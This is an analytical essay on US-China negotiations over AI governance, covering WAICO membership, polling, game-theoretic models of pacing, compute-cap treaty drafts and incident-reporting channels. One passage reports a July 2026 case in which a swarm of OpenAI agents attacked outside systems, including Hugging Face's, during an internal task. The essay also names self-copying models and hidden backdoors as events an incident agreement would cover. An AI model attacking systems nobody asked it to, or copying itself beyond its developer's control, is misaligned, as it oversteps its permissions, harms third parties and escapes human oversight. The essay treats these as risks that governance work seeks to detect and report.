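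On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that remote access "has been curtailed", and he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

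The timing must have strengthened Beijing's suspicion, which Bresnick also notes, that the United States talks about safety to keep China in second place.

Bessent argues that the military point has nothing to do with competition. Cold War history supports the idea that rivals can separate the two. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbour of Haiphong, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies for North Vietnam, and less than three weeks later Nixon signed the first limits on nuclear missiles in Moscow. Throughout those years, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union.

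The AI case is harder, though, because the restrictions apply to the same technology that an agreement would cover. Nixon did not control Moscow's supply of missile parts when he asked it to limit missiles. Chips might also be less useful in bargaining than they appear. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build on Chinese chips. If he is right, an offer to sell more H200s would win few concessions, and China would presumably ask for the better chips that Washington least wants to sell.

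### How close this is to a draft

| Date | What the two governments did | One shared text? | Do their accounts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Endorsed the Bletchley Declaration | Yes, led by Britain | Same text |
| November 2023 | Agreed to hold talks on AI | None published | Yes |
| March and July 2024 | Co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions | Yes, two | Same texts |
| May 2024 | Met in Geneva | No | Each stressed its own complaints |
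| November 2024 | Affirmed human control of nuclear use | No, but matching words | Yes |
| May 2026 | Agreed in Beijing to restart AI talks | None published | Broadly |
| September 2026 | Announced a dialogue and an incident channel | No, but nearly identical sentences | Yes, except for "SI" |
| November 2026 | Discussed AI and human control in Shenzhen | No | Only Bessent reports the military point |

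Since 2023, the two governments have made progress mostly in creating ways to talk. They first agreed to have a conversation, and by September 2026 they had agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for a specific purpose. They have made little progress on obligations. Nothing they have agreed to requires a company to test a model or a government to report an accident by a deadline. Bresnick thinks binding mutual rules are not an option for now because neither side wants to slow down.

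In November 2014, Obama and Xi issued a joint climate announcement with a target for each country. The two governments have issued nothing comparable on AI, and they are even further from anything like the identical drafts of 1967. Their AI talks are closer to the stage before drafting, when officials find out which words the other side can accept. The matching sentences from September suggest that officials already exchange written language in private, and the two governments may have a longer, unpublished framework.

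The incident channel is the most likely subject of a first real text. It needs written procedures to work, those procedures would not limit anybody's models, and both governments have already announced it. A few pages would be enough to define a serious incident, set a time limit, list what to report and name two offices. Rules on releasing models would be much more ambitious. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin column from November 24, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent expects to exchange methods for testing before release, but that would not oblige anyone to use them.

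Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. As of December 5, neither government appeared to have announced a text on AI for the meeting.

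## How other states have responded

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a text, other governments would have to decide whether to negotiate from it. The best available evidence of what they would do is how they have responded so far to AI texts and bodies sponsored by the United States, China and others.

### Who joined WAICO

Eight more states signed WAICO's founding agreement two weeks after the first 29, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the fullest list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

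| Region | Signed July 16 | Signed July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
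| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 members, one fewer than the Chinese Foreign Ministry counts, and neither source names the 38th. None of the 37 belongs to the European Union, though Serbia and Georgia are official candidates. The United States and India are not among the 37 either.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent by ordinary figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. None of the other members trains models near the frontier, so their signatures add little to what China could promise about such models on its own.

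The membership is broader than a group of China's friends. The United States has designated three members, Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan, as major non-NATO allies. Vietnam joined despite its dispute with China in the South China Sea.

### Why they joined

Governments have mostly given practical reasons. Indonesia wants training, infrastructure and a bigger role in AI governance, according to Yuniar's *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (2026). Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke more vaguely of its commitment to AI and digital transformation.

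The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also promised AI cooperation centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in AI.

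These reasons show that the governments want technology and a say in decisions, but they show little about whether they would accept limits on frontier models. The governments may gain some influence. SESEC, which lists a copy of the founding agreement among its sources, says that a Council makes the decisions and can admit observers, but does not explain how the Council votes.

### Why others stayed out

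India is the most important developing country that has not joined WAICO. It sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, making it the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian magazine India's World, attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence over critical technology and to poor relations between the two countries. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* also points to tensions with Beijing. Both explanations come from journalists and analysts rather than the Indian government.

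An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), warned that by staying out, India risked isolation and a weaker voice on AI rules. Indian companies already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, so India could end up using Chinese technical standards it did not help write.

The United States has also discouraged membership in WAICO. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition for securing AI supply chains. India joined the coalition in February 2026. By June it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a related American statement on AI, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (IANS, 2026). In August the State Department drafted a letter to tell those 35 countries to choose the American coalition over WAICO. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the department had not yet sent the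 letter.

Kazakhstan had already joined both. China replied that making countries choose sides would hold back progress and serve nobody, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Indonesia faces a similar problem, because its recent trade agreement with the United States requires it to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could harm American interests. Analysts told Yuniar that membership in WAICO might reduce Indonesia's access to American models.

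The pressure makes the WAICO list harder to interpret. Some states may have stayed out because they dislike the Chinese approach, and others because they feared losing American chips. If the two powers proposed a text together, the second group would no longer have that reason not to join.

### Who signed the other texts

A very different group of states endorsed the American declaration on military AI. Most of its 54 endorsers in early 2024 were European governments and American allies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa did not endorse it. Georgia appears to be the only endorser that later joined WAICO.

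The Paris statement of February 2025, which France steered as host, appealed to both groups.

| State | US military AI declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes |
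| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | Yes |

Germany, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia signed the AI declaration in Paris, although the United States refused. America's allies will evidently sign an AI text that the United States has rejected, at least when the text requires nothing of them. A year later, both the United States and China endorsed the declaration from India's summit.

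This pattern gives only limited support for having third parties draft an agreement. The Paris and New Delhi texts were general and voluntary, and almost any state can accept a text that requires nothing of it. If France or India drafted a text with limits on frontier training, the United States and China might both refuse to sign.

The vote to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI shows how little support the United States had for blocking even a modest UN body. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

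The vote was a clear defeat for the American position that the UN should have no role in AI. The panel can only assess evidence, so the vote does not show that 117 governments want the UN to write binding rules. It also did not measure China's popularity, because China had not proposed the panel.

### What the public thinks

Surveys give a rough idea of whether publics would trust the United States or China to lead the drafting. The most relevant question comes from a Pew Research Center survey in the first half of 2025, which asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and a separate sample of Americans, whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively.

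| Who would regulate AI | Trust (median of 25 countries) | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

More people distrusted each superpower than trusted it. The American lead over China may also be partly due to the choice of countries, since 15 of the 24 surveyed outside the United States are US treaty allies. Only four of the 24 (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) later joined WAICO. Pew did not survey people in China.

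Americans were not very confident in their own government either, with 44 percent trusting it to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent not. A 2025 Ipsos survey asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54 percent did, compared with 31 percent of Americans, the lowest figure of any country surveyed.

General opinion has moved against the United States. In 2025, Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of the job performance of several major powers' leadership. In the results, published in 2026, median approval was 36 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States. Gallup covers far more developing countries than Pew does, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. Gallup's question also wasn't about AI, and someone who dislikes American tariffs might still prefer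 American testers.

The Pew result is better evidence for this purpose, but still limited. Someone who distrusts China to regulate AI may be thinking of censorship inside China rather than a treaty. Pew also did not ask about a text written by the two powers together. People might trust a joint text more than either country's own rules, because each country would be watching the other, or less, because it would look like a deal between great powers. Governments, rather than publics, negotiate treaties, and an opinion poll would hardly have predicted Indonesia's reasons for joining WAICO.

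### The fear that two powers would dictate

Many governments object to the United States and China drafting an agreement together, whatever it says. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026 as a guest of China, argued that a "handful of countries" could not govern AI.

In December Deepayan Basu Ray, who directs the UN's disarmament center for Asia and the Pacific, made a similar case about military AI. Webindia123's *UN frameworks vital for equal voice on military AI rules* (2026) reports his view that only the UN framework gives every member state an equal voice. Both men work for the UN and have an interest in its role, but many smaller states share their concern. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on human control of AI suggests that others are drafting agreements too.

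The November 2026 summit in Shenzhen gave an early indication of how people might react to rules imposed from above. On the day Trump and Xi discussed AI there, they also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a "Declaration toward Peace". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no date. They also called for UN reform and more fuel supplies, and defended the immunity of state officials before international courts. The International Criminal Court has sought Putin's arrest since 2023.

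Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said of the clause on courts, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Croucher (2026) complained in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the three men agreed on little except that they should not answer to anyone, including countries without a UN veto. European allies met separately in Berlin that day.

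Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, was more measured in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*. She pointed out that the leaders had not divided the world into spheres of influence or settled the fate of third countries, and she thought talks on nuclear risk could be useful. But she thought the meeting strengthened Beijing's long-standing message that three powers manage the world's security while other countries watch. She added that many American allies belong to the court and would not welcome the clause on immunity.

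These reactions apply only partly to AI. They come mostly from Western commentators who had Ukraine in mind, and none of the declaration's main points concerns AI. The declaration also protected the states that drafted it, whereas a joint AI text that began by requiring American and Chinese laboratories to test their own models would burden its drafters first, and smaller states would have much less to resent.

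Other states would still have reason to worry about access, because developers everywhere now depend on models from the United States and China. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that weekly use of Chinese models more than doubled to 25 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) by the end of June 2026, 78 percent more than use of American models. That same month, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Sameer Patil, of India's Observer Research Foundation, warned that access to foreign AI "can be shut down overnight". If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop releasing strong open-weight models, a hospital in Nairobi could lose the system it runs on without Kenya having had any say in the decision.

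Supporters of a joint US-Chinese draft can argue that smaller states have often accepted agreements written by rival powers when they got something in return, as many did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Offering concessions persuades most governments, and the obvious concession on AI is the access and training that many WAICO members said they wanted. Concessions work less well with states that expect to become powers themselves. India never accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government still trying to build its first frontier model could find a limit on frontier training just as unfair.

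## Whether a bilateral AI text could be opened to others

A text that only the United States and China had accepted could still be useful, depending on what it covered. Some promises would work between the two even if no other state joined, but others would fail once a third state caught up with them.

### Why two may agree where 190 cannot

If every government at a conference had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, and each decided independently, two governments would both accept it about 98 percent of the time, but 190 would all accept it only about 15 percent of the time. Real governments often follow an ally or a regional group, so unanimity would be more likely than this at a real conference. But under a consensus rule a single objector can block the text, and a state with little at stake in frontier AI can hold it up to win something else.

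With two rivals, the problem is instead that each may be tempted to cheat. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Higher is better, and the American result comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides would rather hold back together (a payoff of 3 each) than race together (1 each), but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the same problem on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

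Verification can change the result. Suppose China cheats while the United States holds back. If nobody notices, China gets 4. If the United States notices in time, it races too, and both get 1. When the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 4 − 3p on average, which is less than the 3 China would get by complying if p is above one third. Inspections must be better when a government thinks it could win more. If winning the race is worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to be above 78 percent.

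People who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligent system would enter a lower value in the table for winning alone, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. If that value is only 2, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back as well. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty is possible is about how high this value should be.

### When a third state can catch up

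Now add a third state that goes on developing AI while the first two hold back.

| | Third state joins or stays behind | Third state stays out and catches up |
|---|---|---|
| The two hold back | 3 each | 0 each |
| The two race | 1 each | 1 each |

If the chance of the third state catching up is q, holding back is worth 3 − 3q to each of the two. That is more than racing is worth if q is below two thirds, and less if q is above it. At first q is probably small, but it grows every year that the two hold back.

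Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. On those rough figures, a bilateral limit would give Washington and Beijing about two years to bring in other countries.

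The third state has a chance q of winning 4 if it stays outside the agreement, so it would want something worth more than 4q to join. A state with a 5 percent chance of catching up would settle for 0.2, while one with a 50 percent chance would want 2, or ten times as much. Training courses and access to models could therefore be enough to persuade most governments, but the few that could break the agreement would want the most. Denying those states chips would reduce q but would also give them a grievance.

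### Proposals for a US-China agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their paper includes a full draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

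An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They could amend the agreement by consensus. Other countries in the agreement could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. Mexico and Sweden had more influence than that over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more flexible, and they expect it to grow. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and members could act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, using force as a last resort.

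An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues also want global coverage, but they describe how it might develop from bilateral steps. The two presidents would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then set up secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about the most dangerous systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Limits would come later. So far the two governments have announced a channel, which is part of the second stage, but have not made the joint declaration.

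Most proposals from 2026 would slow AI development ("pacing") rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democracies would agree on common standards and limits, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China.

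China may not accept a deal on those terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never agree to a pace that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" China to win a mutual deal. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* similarly argues that export controls have slowed China but will not stop it from eventually getting very powerful AI. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules.

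Goldstein and Salib seem right about the incentive. If holding back together means China stays behind forever, its payoff is much less than 3, and it has little reason to choose that option. The export controls could still be useful in bargaining, but only if Washington were willing to relax them. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would keep its lead, opposes relaxing them.

The best published indication of China's terms is a post by its state broadcaster before the September talks, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation. The first condition is that the two sides separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second is that the United States show, including through outside audits, that any rules apply equally to its own companies. The think tank argues that Washington has mostly met the second condition, since Illinois will require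 independent audits from 2028 and federal officials have already delayed some American models. That assessment is too generous while the federal rules remain secret.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in calling for international agreements on AI emergencies and joint research on verification. Yao and Zhang have influence in Beijing but cannot commit the government.

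The Center for American Progress recommended five outcomes for the September talks. The two governments announced one of them, an emergency channel. They also agreed on another round of talks, which partly meets the recommendation for a regular working group on pacing. They did not publish a definition of a genuine threat, a promise to share research on controlling AI, or a joint presidential statement on loss of control.

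### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged research on verification to be less risky than most other work, along with setting common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, which mostly involves writing down what both sides already know.

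Shared infrastructure and joint model evaluations were harder, partly because a test for biological weapons skills can reveal secrets about the weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments plan to exchange testing practices. The risk of revealing secrets supports this plan, because they can do this without showing each other a model or a sensitive test.

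### Doing without a treaty, or starting at the UN

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China can restrain each other without long negotiations. They expect that if either side came close to dominance through AI, the other would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a moratorium without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on.

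Under this kind of deterrence, a government has to judge from espionage when a rival's project has become intolerable, and if it misjudges, it may start a war over an ordinary data center. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly concedes this weakness by proposing inspections, agreed limits on fortifying data centers and a clear ladder of escalation. The two governments would have to settle most of these in advance, preferably in writing, so informal deterrence probably needs at least a small agreement to be safe.

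UN officials would rather start in a forum where every state can take part, but the General Assembly cannot make the United States or China restrain its AI laboratories. The fairest workable compromise is for the two countries to agree on the main commitment and leave the other terms open, including what other members receive and how the agreement is run.

### Four ways to bring in other states

| Route | What other states can change | Legal effect on them | Main weakness |
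|---|---|---|---|
| Open the text for accession | Usually nothing | Binding if they join | Looks like a dictated text |
| Put a joint draft to a forum | Anything the two will accept | Binding if they ratify | Slow; one state may block it |
| Seek General Assembly endorsement | Little, unless the two need votes | None | Gives support but no obligations |
| Adopt matching national rules | Their own version | Only their own law | Easy to repeal or let drift apart |

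The 1963 test ban followed the first route, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the second and third.

Opening a bilateral text for other countries to join suits short agreements that require little of new members. It is the fastest way to bring those countries into a binding agreement, but China would be asking them to accept a text drafted by two other powers, which it once refused to do when the drafters were Washington and Moscow.

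A joint draft needs a forum where other states can change it but no single state can stop it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the obvious disarmament forum, is a poor choice because its 65 members work by consensus and it has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. The G20 includes most of the countries with large AI industries, but it isn't designed for writing treaties, and the United States has asked G20 members not to create new bodies for AI. A special conference with majority voting would be better, although any text with real limits would still need the support of both superpowers.

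General Assembly endorsement would require little of the drafters and would show smaller states that their views counted. The United States has opposed a UN role in AI for two years, but it might accept a vote that merely welcomed a text it had written.

Governments have successfully matched their export controls without a treaty. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. States could similarly adopt the same tests for frontier models. Washington could then avoid a Senate vote on a treaty, though it might still need an ordinary law. Poorer states would get nothing in return for adopting the tests, so this approach is better suited to countries that build models than to those that only use them.

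### Three texts the two could draft

| Test | Human control of nuclear use | Notice of AI incidents | Limits on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Partial: seven other states have nuclear weapons | Strong: the two have most frontier laboratories | Strong, until others catch up |
| Commitment | Needs no new law | Governments can start now; duties on companies may need law | Needs a law and foreign inspectors |
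| Consistency | Both affirmed it in 2024 | Both announced a channel in 2026 | Neither government has proposed it |
| Acceptance | Likely | Likely, if others also get warnings | Doubtful without access and a say |

#### Human control of nuclear use

The US and Chinese presidents agreed on the text's central sentence in Lima in 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests building further practical steps on that agreement. Turning it into a joint draft should take weeks rather than years. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would join. Britain and France have already made the same promise, so the most important state still missing is Russia, which has the largest arsenal.

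Almost nothing about a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions can be verified, because no government will show a rival its launch procedures. Verification matters less here than it would for a limit on AI training, because states have their own reasons to keep the promise. A leader gains very little by secretly letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. States could still build some confidence by describing in general terms where a human must give approval.

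Other states would give up nothing and would face a slightly lower risk of a catastrophe that would harm them too. Some might complain that the text implies nuclear weapons are acceptable as long as a human fires them. The drafters could respond by stating that the text is not an endorsement of possessing the weapons, then invite other states to accede and seek an Assembly vote.

The text would be easy to agree on because it changes so little. Extending it to early-warning systems, which already rely on computers, would be more useful but much harder, because no army will readily discuss them.

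#### Notice of serious AI incidents

An incident agreement is useful with two members and gains value with each new one. The states that most need to join next are those where companies train powerful models or run large data centers. After that, the agreement should be open to every state, because a runaway model could do damage anywhere.

The September announcement did not define which incidents count, and a case from July 2026 shows why that is hard to do. During an internal task, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident alarmed the industry more than any other that year, yet a rule based on deaths or financial losses would not have covered it. Basing the rule on loss of control would have, provided the two sides agreed on what the term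 meant. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese experts use it in many different ways.

The drafters could avoid the phrase by listing observable events, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's computers or attacking a system that nobody had asked it to attack.

Nobody can prove that a government has reported everything, but partial checks are possible. Victims of an attack often keep records, and security companies compare them across borders. Evaluators working inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposes, would make it harder to withhold information if they were allowed to report to their own government. American evaluators are unlikely to get that access in China, so the Chinese government would have to appoint its own and persuade others that they were independent.

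Companies may fear that a notice would teach attackers how to repeat the incident. A two-step notice would help, with an immediate warning about what to protect and technical details sent later to fewer people.

Opening the agreement to other states would give them useful warnings about dangerous AI models. If only Washington and Beijing received these warnings, a hospital in Jakarta might be the last to hear about such a model, and Indonesia would have little reason to support the agreement. Members should therefore have to warn any state at risk, as they must after a nuclear accident.

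The two countries also need practice talking to each other, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making this a habit before the first emergency. Monthly test messages and a yearly exercise would cost little and would show fairly quickly whether China answers.

#### Limits on training frontier models

A training limit would need far more members than the other two texts. The United States and China could begin it, but Taiwan makes most of the chips, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential equipment or memory. Any state able to host a large data center would have to join within a few years, or at least accept controls on its chips. Taiwan's status is a problem for Beijing, but it has come up before. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement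 with the United States and the IAEA.

The verification plan depends on finding chips. Members would have 120 days to declare and gather every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about 12 days at full speed, or a month at a more realistic rate. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers have already brought enough chips into China for hundreds of such clusters. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would force a cheater to run those 1,000 chips for more than three years or hide a much larger site. A strict cap is therefore harder to verify than a loose one, so it may be wiser to start with a loose one. Scher and colleagues would object that a loose cap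 might permit the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent, since nobody knows which level is dangerous.

Neither government comes close to passing the consistency test, and the commitment test is nearly as hard. A state that left the draft agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to imagine the Senate or the Chinese leadership accepting that. American voters may be more open to limits on AI than their government is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

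Other states would get protection from a race they cannot influence. They would also want cheap access to existing models, a share of the permitted computing power and a vote on changes. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers them access and security but no guaranteed vote. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* says that "the rest of the world will follow" once the United States and China lead. That is plausible for states with no hope of catching up, but much less so for others. The paper's proposal is milder, because its limits would apply only when models came close to posing a global threat.

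Advance notice of large training runs would be a more realistic first step than a cap. It would test whether each side could detect the other's undeclared runs, without requiring either to stop any runs.

### How far the Cold War comparison holds

Private companies own the frontier AI models, whereas the nuclear weapons under negotiation in the 1960s belonged to governments. A treaty can still reach private industry, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by letting inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The US government can also act quickly, as it did when it briefly restricted two Anthropic models in 2026. However, controlling a model's release is easier than controlling training inside a company, which would require government staff on site.

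Downloadable weights are a more serious difficulty, because the superpowers could dismantle a missile but cannot recall a released model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Their proposal would not ban these models and would restrict only further large-scale training of them. An agreement could likewise cover only future releases, but this would only partly solve the problem, because dangerous models already released would stay in circulation.

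AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost five years to get from rival drafts to entry into force. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate it falls 243-fold in five years, so a model that needed 10^24 FLOP would need less than 10^22 five years later and would no longer require approval under their draft agreement. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods, and it lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days. Congress might not accept a foreign official changing the rules for American companies. An incident agreement would stay useful longer because it depends on what a model has done, not on how its developers trained it.

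Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot see what a data center is computing. They can still see the building and its power supply, and the chips inside come from very few factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests sealed cameras, chips that report their location, and AI inspectors that would report only whether the rules were being followed, without revealing company secrets. Most of this technology is still immature. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a rival could hide a back door in tools it had helped to build, and they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

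Verification methods were also immature during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but for years Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a real explosion, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Before either government agrees to any limit on AI, American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one data center in each country to check whether they can tell training from ordinary use.
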